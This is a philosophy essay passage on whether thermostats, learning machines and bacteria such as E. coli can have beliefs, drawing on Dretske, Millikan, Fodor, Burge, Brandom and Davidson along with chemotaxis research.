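| What opened the switch | "The room is hot" | "The air at the sensor is hot" | "The metal strip is hot" | "The strip is bent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a heatwave | true | true | true | true |
| a candle under the thermostat | false | true | true | true |
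| sunlight falling on the strip | false | false | true | true |
| a knock that bent the strip | false | false | false | true |

The thermostat is wrong in three of these cases if its state is about the room, but it is never wrong if the state is about the bend in the strip. We cannot tell which reading is right from the causes alone, since all four open the switch.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. Suppose a thought is about whatever causes it, and both dogs and blows to the head can make someone think "dog". The thought would then be about dogs-or-blows-to-the-head, so a person who has it after a blow to the head would be right. Likewise, if the thermostat's state means "hot room or candle or sunlight or knock", any of those causes makes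 it true.

Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, adds that such a theory has the opposite problem, because some cats don't make anyone think "cat". Similarly, a thermostat behind a thick curtain may keep the furnace on in a room that is already hot.

Fodor's own solution relies on what Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, calls asymmetric causal dependencies. Roughly, a cow at dusk can make me think "horse" only because horses do. If horses stopped having this effect, cows would stop too, but horses would go on having it even if cows didn't, so the thought is about horses. This does not help with the thermostat, because a candle and a hot room both open the switch by heating the strip, and neither effect depends on the other. If anything, both depend on the strip being hot, which would make the state about the strip. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has solved the problem in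 general. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, reports a conversation in which three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University took it as accepted wisdom that nobody had.

### Functions that people assign

Dretske's 1981 theory tied knowledge to information, and his later work made the possibility of error central. *Misrepresentation* (1986) uses the example of a doorbell. Normally, the bell's ringing means that someone is pressing the button. If a short circuit makes it ring when nobody is pressing the button, the ringing does not indicate that anyone is. In this sense, which Dretske called natural meaning, the ringing cannot mean something false. But the bell's function is to indicate that someone is pressing the button, and we ordinarily take it to mean this even when the wiring has failed. Dretske called this functional meaning. On his view, a state can misrepresent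 something only if it has the function of indicating it.

This gives a simple answer to the candle case. An engineer chose the metal strip because its curve varies with the temperature, and householders buy the device to control room temperature. If this gives the strip the function of indicating how warm the room is, the candle makes it misrepresent how warm the room is.

However, the answer changes with people's purposes. If someone mounts an identical device over a workbench as a flame alarm, a candle is what it is supposed to detect. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) gives the example of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck from the same stock and work equally well. The machine still goes into the same physical state when it accepts a coin, but a US quarter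 now counts as a fake.

Dretske agreed that this sort of meaning depends on us. Dennett quotes his remark that assigned functions are "tainted with the purposes, intentions and beliefs" of the people who assign them. Dretske had a good reason to want a kind of meaning that doesn't depend on us. In an essay that Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes at length, he compared explaining thought to writing a recipe for candy. The recipe can't list candy as an ingredient, and an explanation of thought can't rely on an engineer's thoughts. The engineer's purposes can explain why the thermostat counts as wrong, but not how anything came to have thoughts.

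### Why the switch runs the furnace

Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) to find functions that nobody assigns. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) explain the distinction with a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The warmth is the triggering cause, because it bends the strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. The structuring cause is whatever explains why someone connected the thermostat to the door. Perhaps an open door cools the house or lets the dog out in warm weather, or perhaps the friend connected them as a joke.

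In an ordinary thermostat, falling temperature triggers the furnace. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to connect the switch to the furnace and not to the washing machine, an example from *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993). What the strip indicates is part of that explanation, since the engineer would not have used a strip that didn't respond to temperature. But it influenced the wiring through the engineer's beliefs.

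Dretske thought that learning could give an internal state a function, as an engineer does when designing a thermostat. For example, a rat in a cage with a light and a lever might have a brain state, C, that indicates that the light is on but does not yet make the rat press the lever. The rat at first presses the lever by chance, and gets food only if the light is on. After enough repetitions, C comes to cause the pressing. It gained this control because it indicated the light, so on Dretske's account it now has the function of indicating the light, and counts as a belief or at least a simple forerunner of one. If something else later puts the rat into state C in the dark, the rat is wrong, whatever the experimenter thinks. Dretske also counted the rat's tendency to form such connections when they lead to food as a desire.

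Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's requirement in three parts:

1. Some kind of internal state correlates with a feature of the surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

An ordinary thermostat meets the first condition but not the second. Its sensor controls the furnace from the day it leaves the factory.

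Dretske returned to the subject in *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), arguing that an action is purposeful only if thought controls the behaviour: "the thinking must explain the doing." His example of something that falls short was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Botanists say it does this to attract pollinators. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes Dretske's reply that the plants would change colour whether or not this attracted any. Similarly, a thermostat would keep closing its switch on cold mornings even if the furnace never lit.

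That is a fair description of one plant in one summer. But if the colour change brings pollinators, its success over many generations may be why the plants still do it.

### Functions from a history of selection

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that a thing's function depends on its history, not on what it does now or is disposed to do. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which helped their owners leave descendants with hearts. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can no longer perform it.

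Under her definition, roughly, a thing can get the function of producing a result in two ways. It can be a copy of earlier things that produced that result, provided that it exists partly because they did. It can also be made by something whose own function is to produce that result by making things of this kind. A factory thermostat probably qualifies both ways. Manufacturers keep copying the design because it controls furnaces well enough to sell, and the design came from an engineer's intentions, whose function is to get things done. The first thermostat wasn't a copy of an earlier one, so it could qualify only through its maker's intentions.

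Millikan also helps with whether the state is about the room or the strip. She distinguished the part of a system that produces a signal from the part that uses it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses help the monkeys survive if there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake respectively, so each call is true when its predator is there. In a thermostat, the sensor produces the signal and the furnace control uses it. Turning the furnace off serves its purpose if the room is warm enough, not merely if the strip is bent, so the signal caused by the candle is false. The signal could also mean that the people in the room are warm enough, so the distinction narrows down the content without settling it.

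Dennett argued that the difference between functions assigned by a maker and natural functions cannot matter much for belief. He imagined someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule they sleep in. The robot has to find energy, make plans, learn from its errors and form alliances with other robots. If no artefact can have more than derived intentionality, neither can this robot, however clever it becomes. But natural selection built us as "survival machines" for our genes, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase. Dennett concluded that, by the same reasoning, our intentionality is derived too.

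The robot's builder has thoughts and genes have none. This difference between the two cases matters to Dretske because explaining our thoughts by selection doesn't presuppose thoughts. Dennett accepted that natural selection involves no representation at all. His more damaging point is that selection leaves some questions about content without an answer. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye may have signalled "fly" falsely or "small dark moving thing" truly. Dennett held that when both interpretations have good support, there is no further fact about which is correct.

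Some philosophers take the opposite view. Bauer quotes one of them, Davies, as holding that intentions fix the functions of artefacts but "nothing fixes the functions of natural systems". If so, a thermostat that responds to a candle's heat instead of the room's temperature has failed at something, but a frog that swallows a pellet has not. That would be an odd result for anyone who uses functions to show why frogs have beliefs and thermostats don't.

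### A thermostat that learns

Suppose a thermostat has a clock and a memory. On weekdays the householder gets up at 6.30 and turns the dial up to 20 degrees, then turns it down to 16 when leaving at 8. The device records each change along with the time and the day. After a month it makes the changes by itself.

The new thermostat has learned a list of times and settings, but nothing about temperature, and the connection between a cold sensor and the furnace is still the one the factory built in. Learning has therefore changed the target, which is usually compared to a desire rather than a belief. According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, Dretske himself made this comparison in *Explaining Behavior*, with the temperature indicator in the role of belief and the desired temperature in the role of desire. A candle would throw off the new thermostat just as it did the old one, and the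 reasons for doubting that the old one had a false belief about the room apply to the new one too.

The clock is a better candidate. Its 6.30 state correlates with the householder's getting up, so the first condition holds if we set aside holidays and illness, as Dretske set aside unusual conditions in general. The 6.30 state now turns up the heating, which it did not do before the device learned. It gained this control because of the correlation, since if the householder had got up at 8, the 8 o'clock state would have gained it instead. All three conditions seem to hold, so when the thermostat heats the house on a public holiday for someone who is still asleep, it apparently has a false belief.

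It is less clear what the belief is about. At 6.30 the householder gets up, turns on a light, and turns up the dial. The device detects only the change to the dial, so it would have learned the same schedule if a lodger had turned the dial while the householder slept. The content that best fits its training is "Someone is about to turn the dial up", which concerns neither the temperature nor whether anyone is awake.

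Dretske might have accepted this modest belief. He wrote in a letter, which Dennett quotes, that we could in principle create an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was created. But Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. The two statements are compatible if he meant that whatever a machine learns for itself is not artificial, because its maker did not put it there.

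A defender who wanted to exclude the device could point to how it learns. The rat wants food regardless of what the experimenter wants, whereas the thermostat copies the dial because an engineer decided that copying it would count as success. So even if nobody directly assigned a function to the 6.30 state, the engineer set the standard by which it acquired one.

Butlin objects instead that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier trained on correctly labelled pictures, also meets them, yet it does not seem to pursue any goal. Butlin's subject is agency, which for Dretske goes together with belief. He proposes that an agent must have learned to produce its outputs because of their consequences, including their effects on its later inputs. The schedule-learner fails this test because, like AlexNet, it receives the correct answer for each case, and it learns nothing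 from the effects of its own heating.

A thermostat that learns could meet Dretske's requirement. Imagine one that leaves the factory with no connection between its temperature readings and its furnace. Every ten minutes it either runs the furnace or doesn't, at first at random, and it gains points for comfort and loses them for using fuel. Since running the furnace affects later temperatures, it has to learn from the consequences of its actions. After some weeks it runs the furnace when the reading is low. Its temperature state now controls the furnace because of what that state indicates, which is the requirement the ordinary thermostat didn't meet.

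Whether a candle near the sensor can cause a trained thermostat to make an error depends on how the thermostat earned points during training. If it earned points whenever its own sensor read 20, a warm sensor was always as good as a warm room, and nothing in its training makes its response to the candle an error. If the points instead depended on people in the room pressing a button when they felt cold, high readings came to control the furnace because they occurred when the room was warm. There is then a good case for calling the thermostat's state false when the candle produces a high reading in a cold room.

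Fodor raised a difficulty that applies to both machines. Dretske's account needs a point at which learning stops and the state's meaning is fixed, because until then an unusual case is just more training. According to Dennett, Fodor asked whether a whistle blows to mark the end of practice. On some thermostats, a button that locks the schedule could serve as that whistle. If a thermostat keeps learning, heating the house too early on a holiday might be a mistake about the old schedule or training for a new one.

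### Copies, cuckoos and other unlearned cases

The learning condition makes belief depend on the past, which many people find hard to accept. Suppose the householder copies the locked schedule onto a new thermostat. The two devices will switch at the same times and make the same mistake on the next holiday, but only the first has learned anything. Ludwig argues that if you were convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain that person's actions by citing their reasons. On Dretske's account you could not, since five minutes leaves hardly any time for learning.

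One can soften the result for the copied schedule. Its entries are there because the originals correlated with someone's turning the dial, so the copy might inherit its function, as it plainly could on Millikan's account. This reply fails if a memory fault happens to produce the same list of times. Butlin accepts the same kind of result for people. He thinks that a perfect replica of an adult human who emerged by chance from a swamp would not immediately be an agent. A comparison that Dretske used for another purpose supports this view. A perfect imitation of a $100 bill is not a $100 bill, because the right office did not issue it. But a good forgery can be spent like a real bill until somebody checks it. If beliefs are supposed to explain what their owner does now, it is strange that a difference in origin could remove the belief without changing anything it explains.

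Ludwig makes the related argument that a state's function cannot explain how the state came to control behaviour. The rat's state came to cause lever-pressing because it *indicated* the light, and it acquired the *function* of indicating the light only once it had that control. Likewise, we can explain why the schedule starts the furnace at 6.30 by describing what happened at 6.30 last month, without adding that the clock state now means something. Ludwig also objects that a belief has no single effect. Someone who thinks you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. This is a serious problem for an account of people but hardly affects a thermostat, where one state does lead to one action. Lockery and Stich similarly thought that the theory as a whole fitted animal learning well and human thought badly.

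The learning condition also excludes innate concepts and beliefs. Dretske allowed in 1981 that some concepts might be innate, but in later letters to Dennett he denied that any concepts or beliefs could be. Dennett's counterexample is the cuckoo chick, which hatches in another bird's nest and at once tries to roll the other eggs over the edge. If somebody puts an egg-shaped stone in the nest and the chick pushes it out, it is natural to say that the chick took the stone for an egg. On Dretske's view, the chick can't have mistaken the stone for anything, because it has had no time to learn what eggs are.

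Dennett asked why evolution or design could not do what learning does. Butlin considers the obvious answer, that plants and thermostats would then qualify, and finds it unsatisfying. He suggests that a better answer might appeal to autonomy, meaning a system's independence from the information used in its original design. The thermostat's threshold of 19 degrees reflects what an engineer knew about comfortable rooms, while the rat learned about the light for itself. But the cuckoo chick is no more independent of its origins than the thermostat, so anyone who thinks the chick really mistakes the stone for an egg has to accept that selection, and not only learning, can supply functions. The thermostat's failure to learn is then no longer a reason to deny that it can be wrong, and the case against it has to rest on its functions coming from people.

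## Whether belief needs concepts, inference or perception of objects

Suppose a thermostat's state has a function, whoever gave it one, and a nearby candle can make that state false. A faulty fuel gauge can be wrong in the same sense, and few people think it believes the tank is full. Several philosophers have therefore held that a mind needs more than states that can be wrong. Their conditions concern what a system can respond to, whether it perceives objects, how its thoughts fit together, and whether it knows what a belief is.

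### Crumpled shirts

Jerry Fodor treated a belief as a computational relation to a sentence in a "language of thought" encoded in the brain. His critics asked which creatures have such states. If people have states with content, then presumably dogs do too, and perhaps even paramecia, which are single-celled organisms. Fodor accepted that he needed a principled limit, and he looked for it in the way a system responds to its surroundings. Brandom later did the same with a different test.

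Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, sets out the answer Fodor gave in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986). Fodor conceded that without a dividing line, we would have no good reason to deny content even to paper clips. He drew the line using the difference between properties that figure in laws of nature, which he called nomic, and properties that do not. Brightness is nomic because a law links the light falling on a photocell to the current it produces. Being a crumpled shirt is not nomic. Such a shirt may be cotton or silk, white or striped, and no law covers crumpled shirts as such, so nobody could build a sensor that detects them directly. Yet a person can pick one out of a pile. To do so, they have to infer that it is a crumpled shirt from what their eyes do detect, such as edges and shading. Fodor thought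 this inference required a mental representation.

A thermostat responds to temperature, and a law governs how its metal strip bends. It does not respond to whether a room is "too cold", which may seem a better candidate for a non-nomic property, since a room that is too cold for a family may be fine for storing cheese. If the family moves out and a cheesemaker moves in, the thermostat still starts the furnace at 19°C, although that is now too warm. McCarthy conceded this when he denied that the thermostat has the concept of "too cold".

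A dog that recognises its lead and an infant who recognises her bottle probably both pass Fodor's test. Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, thinks that birds, bees, spiders and even ants very likely have some sort of language of thought.

Simple machines may also pass Fodor's test. Being a US quarter is not a nomic property, because it depends on which mint struck the coin and with what authority. A drinks machine accepts quarters by measuring nomic properties, such as size and weight. If that counts as responding to their being quarters, then drinks machines have mental representations. If it counts only as responding to size and weight, a critic can say that the person with the iron responds only to a very long list of patterns of light. We could reject that description if we already knew that the person's response involved a mental representation, but the test was supposed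 to establish that. Silvers likewise concluded that counterexamples left Fodor's arguments inconclusive.

### The same size at different distances

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argued that representation begins with perception, and that many states other philosophers call representations only register information. *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity* reports him as holding that we cannot reduce representation to reliable causation, or even to correlation backed by a function. On this view, Dretske's and Millikan's accounts count too many states as representations. Burge's argument rests on scientific practice. Psychologists who study vision explain what people and animals see by citing states that can be accurate or inaccurate, whereas we can explain a thermostat's sensor completely by what bends it and what it is for.

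The mark of perception, for Burge, is constancy, in which a system keeps track of one property in the world while the stimulation reaching its senses changes. Size is a good example. A mug looks the same size across a table as it does close up, though the image it casts on the eye is much smaller. One way to recover the size is to use the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight, which narrows as an object gets further away. For eyes 6.5 cm apart, the figures are as follows:

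| Object | Angle it fills | Angle between lines of sight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm mug at 50 cm | 11.4° | 7.4° | 1.54 |
| 10 cm mug at 1 m | 5.7° | 3.7° | 1.54 |
| 5 cm cup at 50 cm | 5.7° | 7.4° | 0.77 |

The distant mug and the small cup fill the same angle, so the size of the image cannot distinguish them. Multiplying the ratio by 6.5 cm does distinguish them, giving about 10 cm for the mug at both distances and 5 cm for the cup. Real visual systems use many other cues, but the ratio is enough to separate the size of the object from the size of its image.

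A thermostat with a single temperature sensor has no equivalent of the second angle. When its strip warms from 18 to 22 degrees, the room may have got warmer or the sun may be shining on the strip, and the thermostat goes into the same state either way.

However, an engineer could easily supply the missing quantity. Suppose that full sunlight warms the strip by four degrees. The engineer could add a light sensor and a circuit that subtracts up to four degrees in proportion to the light. If the room stays at 18 degrees when the sun comes out, the strip rises from 18 to 22, but the corrected figure stays at 18. The device therefore tracks one property, the room's temperature, through changing stimulation. Burge could reply that it merely adjusts one reading by another, but the calculation with the two angles does the same.

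A better reply is that the corrected figure is not about any particular thing. Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge* summarises the theory as holding that a perceiving organism attributes properties to objects around it. Someone who sees the mug attributes a size to *that mug*, and can follow it as it moves along the table. The improved thermostat cannot single out one thing from another. If this is what excludes it, constancy alone isn't enough, and the theory needs an account of what singling out an object involves.

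Burge thought many animals meet his condition. He did not require language, and he believed perceptual psychology had shown that human infants and many other creatures perceive. Some critics think his condition is still too strict. Liang (2018) argues in *Is Perception the Origin of Objectivity?* that perception of the external world, especially vision, is not the most primitive kind of objective representation.

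For Burge, passing the test does not make a creature a believer, because perception is distinct from thought with propositional content. A spider might see a fly without believing anything about it. A review of *Origins of Objectivity* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that perception and thought are hard to separate in people, because our perceptual and conceptual capacities work together fluidly, and that Burge's neat distinction makes this difficult to explain.

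### Thoughts with movable parts

Someone who can think that the kitchen is cold and that the soup is salty can presumably also think that the soup is cold. In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans made this a general requirement, the generality constraint. *The generality of particular thought* states that a subject who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, *a* is *H* and so on, and that *b* is *F*, *c* is *F* and so on, for some reasonable range of cases. The idea is that thinking that the soup is cold uses two abilities, one for thinking of the soup and one for thinking of things as cold. If these are separate abilities, each should be available without the other.

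McCarthy's thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, which looks like one *a* with three properties, but it has no *b*. It cannot believe that the hall is too cold, and since all its beliefs are about the room, no part of its state stands for the room in particular. The state does not have parts that can be recombined, as the words in "The room is too cold" can.

A controller for a larger house could come closer to meeting the constraint. Suppose it serves five rooms and stores each report as a pair, with one code for the room and another for "too cold", "too hot" or "OK". Eight codes then give fifteen possible states, and the code for the hall is the same whatever the hall's condition. Five separate thermostats that share no codes could heat the house identically. The constraint therefore distinguishes between systems that behave alike, whereas Dennett's account does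 not.

Whether the five-room controller meets the generality constraint depends on what counts as a reasonable range. On a strict reading it fails, because it cannot represent the hall as dusty or the soup as cold. But a strict reading may also exclude most animals, and *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for a strong version of the constraint before defending a weaker one. Carruthers (2012) goes further in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, arguing that some versions are badly motivated and that the others support the claim that invertebrates have concepts. A honeybee's dance, for example, indicates the direction and distance of food, and bees can combine many directions with many distances.

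Creatures also differ in how freely they recombine concepts. A person can decide, for no reason, to imagine the soup on the roof. In *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, Danón (2022) discusses Elisabeth Camp's suggestion that many animals form new combinations only when something causes them to, and argues for finer distinctions within that group. The five-room controller would be at the bottom of any such scale, because it combines "hall" with "too cold" only when the sensor in the hall registers cold.

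The constraint has another weakness as a test of belief. It describes what a thinker can do, but Quilty-Dunn defends a view on which a concept is a certain kind of representation, and having one requires no particular mental ability. On that view, failing to recombine concepts would not by itself prove that a creature has none. The view gives little support to the claim that a simple thermostat has concepts, though, because nobody has found a representation of the right kind inside one.

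### Parrots, rust and reasons

A trainer can teach a parrot to say "That's red" when it is shown red things. The philosopher Robert Brandom compares this parrot with a thermostat that turns on a furnace at 60 degrees Fahrenheit, and with a lump of iron that rusts only in some surroundings. Each gives a repeatable response to things of one kind, and in that sense classifies what is around it. A person who glances at a ball and says "That's red" also classifies it in this sense, without working anything out. Brandom asks what makes her response a genuine report.

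Brandom agrees that the speaker, unlike the parrot, is aware of the colour or understands what she is saying, but he finds this answer uninformative. He takes a fuller one from Wilfrid Sellars, on which a response has conceptual content if it plays a role in making claims and in giving and asking for reasons. The speaker treats "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" and as ruling out "That's green". The parrot does none of this, so its words have meaning only for us.

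If Sellars was right, nobody can have just one concept, because having a concept is partly knowing how it relates to others. On his view, a language also couldn't consist entirely of reports like "That's red", because a response is a report only if something follows from it. This conflicts directly with McCarthy's policy of ascribing mental qualities one at a time.

The required inferences need not involve formal logic. In one of Brandom's examples, someone learns that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton and concludes that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. Anyone who understands "east" and "west" accepts that step, even if they have never heard of a valid argument.

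The simple thermostat draws no conclusions, since its "too cold" state turns on the furnace but doesn't lead to a further claim. Its switch cannot be on and off at once, but only because of its shape, and a door that cannot be both open and shut doesn't treat the two as contradictory. Dennett's enriched thermostat is a better candidate for inference, since it can infer from "Winnipeg" and "December" that it is probably somewhere cold. Brandom would ask whether it treats that conclusion as one it *ought* to draw or merely goes from one state to the next. It is hard to say what would count as evidence that it treats the conclusion this way, unless it could defend the conclusion to someone who questioned it.

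Infants and dogs fail this test along with the parrot. Brandom, in *Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, draws the dividing line between sentience and sapience, and says that for Sellars's purposes the difference between a sentient animal and a responsive artefact has no essential bearing on knowledge. This grouping is uncomfortable, because a dog that finds its bowl empty may nudge the cupboard where the food is kept, which looks much more like using one piece of information to reach another than anything iron does.

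Quilty-Dunn's evidence challenges Brandom's condition more directly. He argues that the representations by which we perceive objects are already conceptual and have propositional structure, and that they develop before a creature can use them in inference. If so, their content cannot come from inference. Brandom could still use his condition to explain what it takes to make a judgement that one can answer for, but it would no longer show that creatures that do not take part in giving reasons have no beliefs.

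### Surprise

Donald Davidson required more for belief than any of these. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he wrote that having beliefs, desires and other such attitudes makes an animal or anything else rational, and he thought that only creatures with language have them. He did not try to settle whether dolphins are rational, or whether only their origin keeps computers from being rational.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs his main argument, which for belief comes to this:

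1. Whatever has beliefs has the concept of belief.
2. Whatever has the concept of belief has a language.
3. Therefore, whatever has beliefs has a language.

Davidson used surprise to support the first step. Suppose a woman believes there is milk in the fridge, opens the door and finds none. She is surprised, and on Davidson's view her surprise involves recognising that her belief was false. To recognise this, she needs the idea that things can be different from how she believes they are.

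For the second step, Davidson relied on what he called triangulation. A teacher and a learner respond to the same object and to each other's responses, and he thought that only this makes it possible to say which of the many causes of the learner's response her thought is about. A thermostat's state also has several causes, in the room, in the air at the sensor and in the strip. A householder responds to the room's temperature too, but she and the thermostat do not correct each other about it, so on his view nothing makes the thermostat's state about the room rather than the air at the sensor or the strip.

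A simple thermostat cannot be surprised. When the room is colder than the dial setting, it registers a mismatch between the world and a goal, not between the world and an expectation. Davidson compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, and wrote that "neither apparatus nor organism masters a concept in the process" (quoted in Couto, 2022, *Can There be Thought Without Words?*).

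Most people find it incredible that infants and dogs believe nothing, and Roskies argues that the evidence supports them. Her reply depends on what "the concept of belief" means. In the demanding sense, having the concept includes understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Psychologists have traditionally held that children acquire this understanding at about four, but children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". If these younger children have beliefs, then belief doesn't require the concept of belief, and the first step is false. Some newer experiments suggest that infants understand false belief before they can talk. If so, the concept doesn't require language, and the second step is false instead.

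In its weaker sense, the concept of belief requires only a grasp of the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. Surprise would then be good evidence that a creature has the concept, and surprise does not seem to need language. In experiments by the psychologist Karen Wynn, infants as young as five months watched two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies concludes that the argument works only if "concept of belief" changes meaning between its two steps.

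This reply raises a problem about machines. A heating controller that records how fast the house warms up might predict 20 degrees by seven o'clock, compare that with a reading of 17 and correct its record. If longer looking is enough to show surprise in an infant, someone has to explain why this correction does not show surprise in a controller. The infant may differ in having expectations about all sorts of things, or in feeling something, but neither difference is about having the concept of belief. It may be more sensible to say that both the infant and the controller detect errors, and that detecting an error need not involve thinking of it as an error.

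Couto reads Davidson more mildly, as doubting that we could ever confirm that animals think rather than denying that they do. Suppose a dog called Fido wags his tail when his owner, who happens to be the president of the United States, comes home. On this reading, because Fido can't speak, nothing in his behaviour can settle whether he believes that his owner is home or that the president is, and describing him as a believer is justified only because it is useful, as it is with thermostats and heat-seeking missiles. The comparison seems unfair. We decline to attribute beliefs to a thermostat because we know its whole mechanism and can explain its behaviour completely without them, but nobody can do this for a dog.

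### One notion or several

Stich's *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979) argued that the question has no obvious answer, and that the issue is whether our concept of belief properly applies to animals rather than what animals are like. Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* also traces the debate mainly to disagreement about the nature of belief. Much of the disagreement in this section has the same source. Burge described what it takes to perceive an object, and Brandom described what it takes to make a claim that one can defend. A dog might perceive objects without being able to make such claims, and both men could agree on everything the dog does.

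Davidson's and Burge's accounts do conflict on one point. Davidson thought that nothing settles what a creature's thoughts are about until it communicates with another creature, while Burge thought that perception already represents particular things in the world. They cannot both be right about an infant watching a toy disappear behind a screen. The experiments on infants favour Burge, because it is hard to describe what the infants expected without mentioning the toys.

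A machine also need not meet these conditions in any fixed order. The controller with five rooms recombines its codes but can respond to sunlight as if the room were warm. The one with a light sensor corrects for the sun but cannot represent a second room, and the one that predicts the morning temperature may do neither. An engineer could build all three abilities into one device that only heats a house. That device would have a better claim to belief than a metal strip and a switch but, like a dog, would still fail Brandom's test and Davidson's.

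## Bacteria and other simple living controllers

*Escherichia coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut and is about a thousandth of a millimetre across. It has no nervous system, but it can find food. Biologists understand unusually well how it does this, so we can compare it with a thermostat part by part and ask whether being alive makes any difference to what it can believe.

### Runs and tumbles

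The cell swims with about six thin, corkscrew-shaped filaments, each turned by its own motor. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path, which biologists call a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments pull in different directions and the cell tumbles almost in place. It then sets off again in a roughly random direction.

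In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured these movements with a microscope that automatically followed single cells. In a track that Lecuit reproduces in *Cellular Motility*, a normal cell makes 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of 21.2 micrometres per second. A mutant that does not respond to chemicals makes one run in 7.2 seconds. In *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Berg (1988) put the average run at about one second and the average tumble at about a tenth of a second.

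If a run carries the cell towards more of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, the cell tends to run for longer before it tumbles. Runs in the wrong direction keep their usual length, so Berg called the cell an "optimist". The cell drifts towards food only because runs in that direction last longer, not because it steers. When Berg simulated 100 cells for ten minutes each, they moved up the gradient at 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8 per cent of their swimming speed.

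The cell has to find the right direction by comparing the present with the recent past. Comparing its front with its back wouldn't work, because a moving cell always absorbs more molecules in front, so every direction would register as an improvement. Brown and Berg confirmed in 1974 that cells compare over time, by putting them in a well-mixed solution where an enzyme steadily produced an attractant. All the runs became longer, even though no direction was better than any other.

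### A memory of four seconds

To find out how far back the comparison goes, researchers fixed a cell to glass by the stub of one filament, so that the motor spun the whole cell. They then released a pulse of attractant beside it, lasting as little as 0.02 seconds. The motor was more likely than usual to turn anticlockwise for about a second, then less likely than usual for the next three seconds, before returning to normal. The total decrease in likelihood equalled the total increase.

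Segall, Block and Berg (1986) concluded in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* that the cell weights the past second positively and the three seconds before it negatively, and responds to the difference. In a steady concentration, the two parts cancel. If the concentration rises by one unit per second, and readings within each period count equally, the difference is always two units, because the middles of the two periods are two seconds apart.

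A longer memory would help little, because the cell would probably have tumbled several times in the meantime. Even without tumbling, random knocks from water molecules turn it well off course within about ten seconds. *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* (2025) still uses the four-second figure to simulate how bacteria move when the gradient itself changes.

The cell stores its record of the past by attaching small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to its receptors. Segall and colleagues tested mutants that lacked the enzymes for adding and removing these tags. The mutants responded to the attractant level over the most recent second much as normal cells do, but they did not compare it with earlier levels. After a small, lasting increase in attractant, they were still responding 12 seconds later.

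### Integral feedback

A normal cell's response dies away even if the attractant stays. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) explained this with integral feedback, the standard engineering method by which a controller with a running total of past errors can cancel a steady heat leak. In a simplified form, let *a* be the activity of the receptors, which makes tumbling more likely, and *m* the number of methyl groups on them. Attractant lowers *a*, and methyl groups raise it. The number of methyl groups changes at the rate

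d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*),

where *a*₀ is the activity to which the receptors always return. While *a* is below *a*₀, methyl groups accumulate and push it back up, and they stop accumulating only when *a* equals *a*₀.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that *a* = *m* − *L*, where *L* is the concentration of attractant, and that *a*₀ is 1. With no attractant, *m* settles at 1. If *L* jumps to 0.6, *a* drops to 0.4 and the cell tumbles less. Then *m* climbs to 1.6, which brings *a* back to 1. The cell now tumbles as often as before, but the extra methyl groups remain as a record of the new concentration.

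The constant *k* affects how quickly this happens but not the end result. Earlier work had shown that cells still adapt precisely even when the amounts of the proteins involved change dramatically, and Yi and colleagues argued that only some form of integral control could make adaptation so robust. Adaptation also keeps the receptors from saturating. According to the lecture *Robustness and Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the cells can respond to attractants across five orders of magnitude in concentration.

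### What the cell has and what it lacks

| | Simple thermostat | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | one bit, for the last threshold reached | a graded record of the past few seconds |
| Responds to | the temperature | changes in concentration |
| Target | a band of temperatures | a level of receptor activity |
| Inputs | one | amino acids, sugars, oxygen, some repellents |
| Output | furnace on or off | run or tumble |

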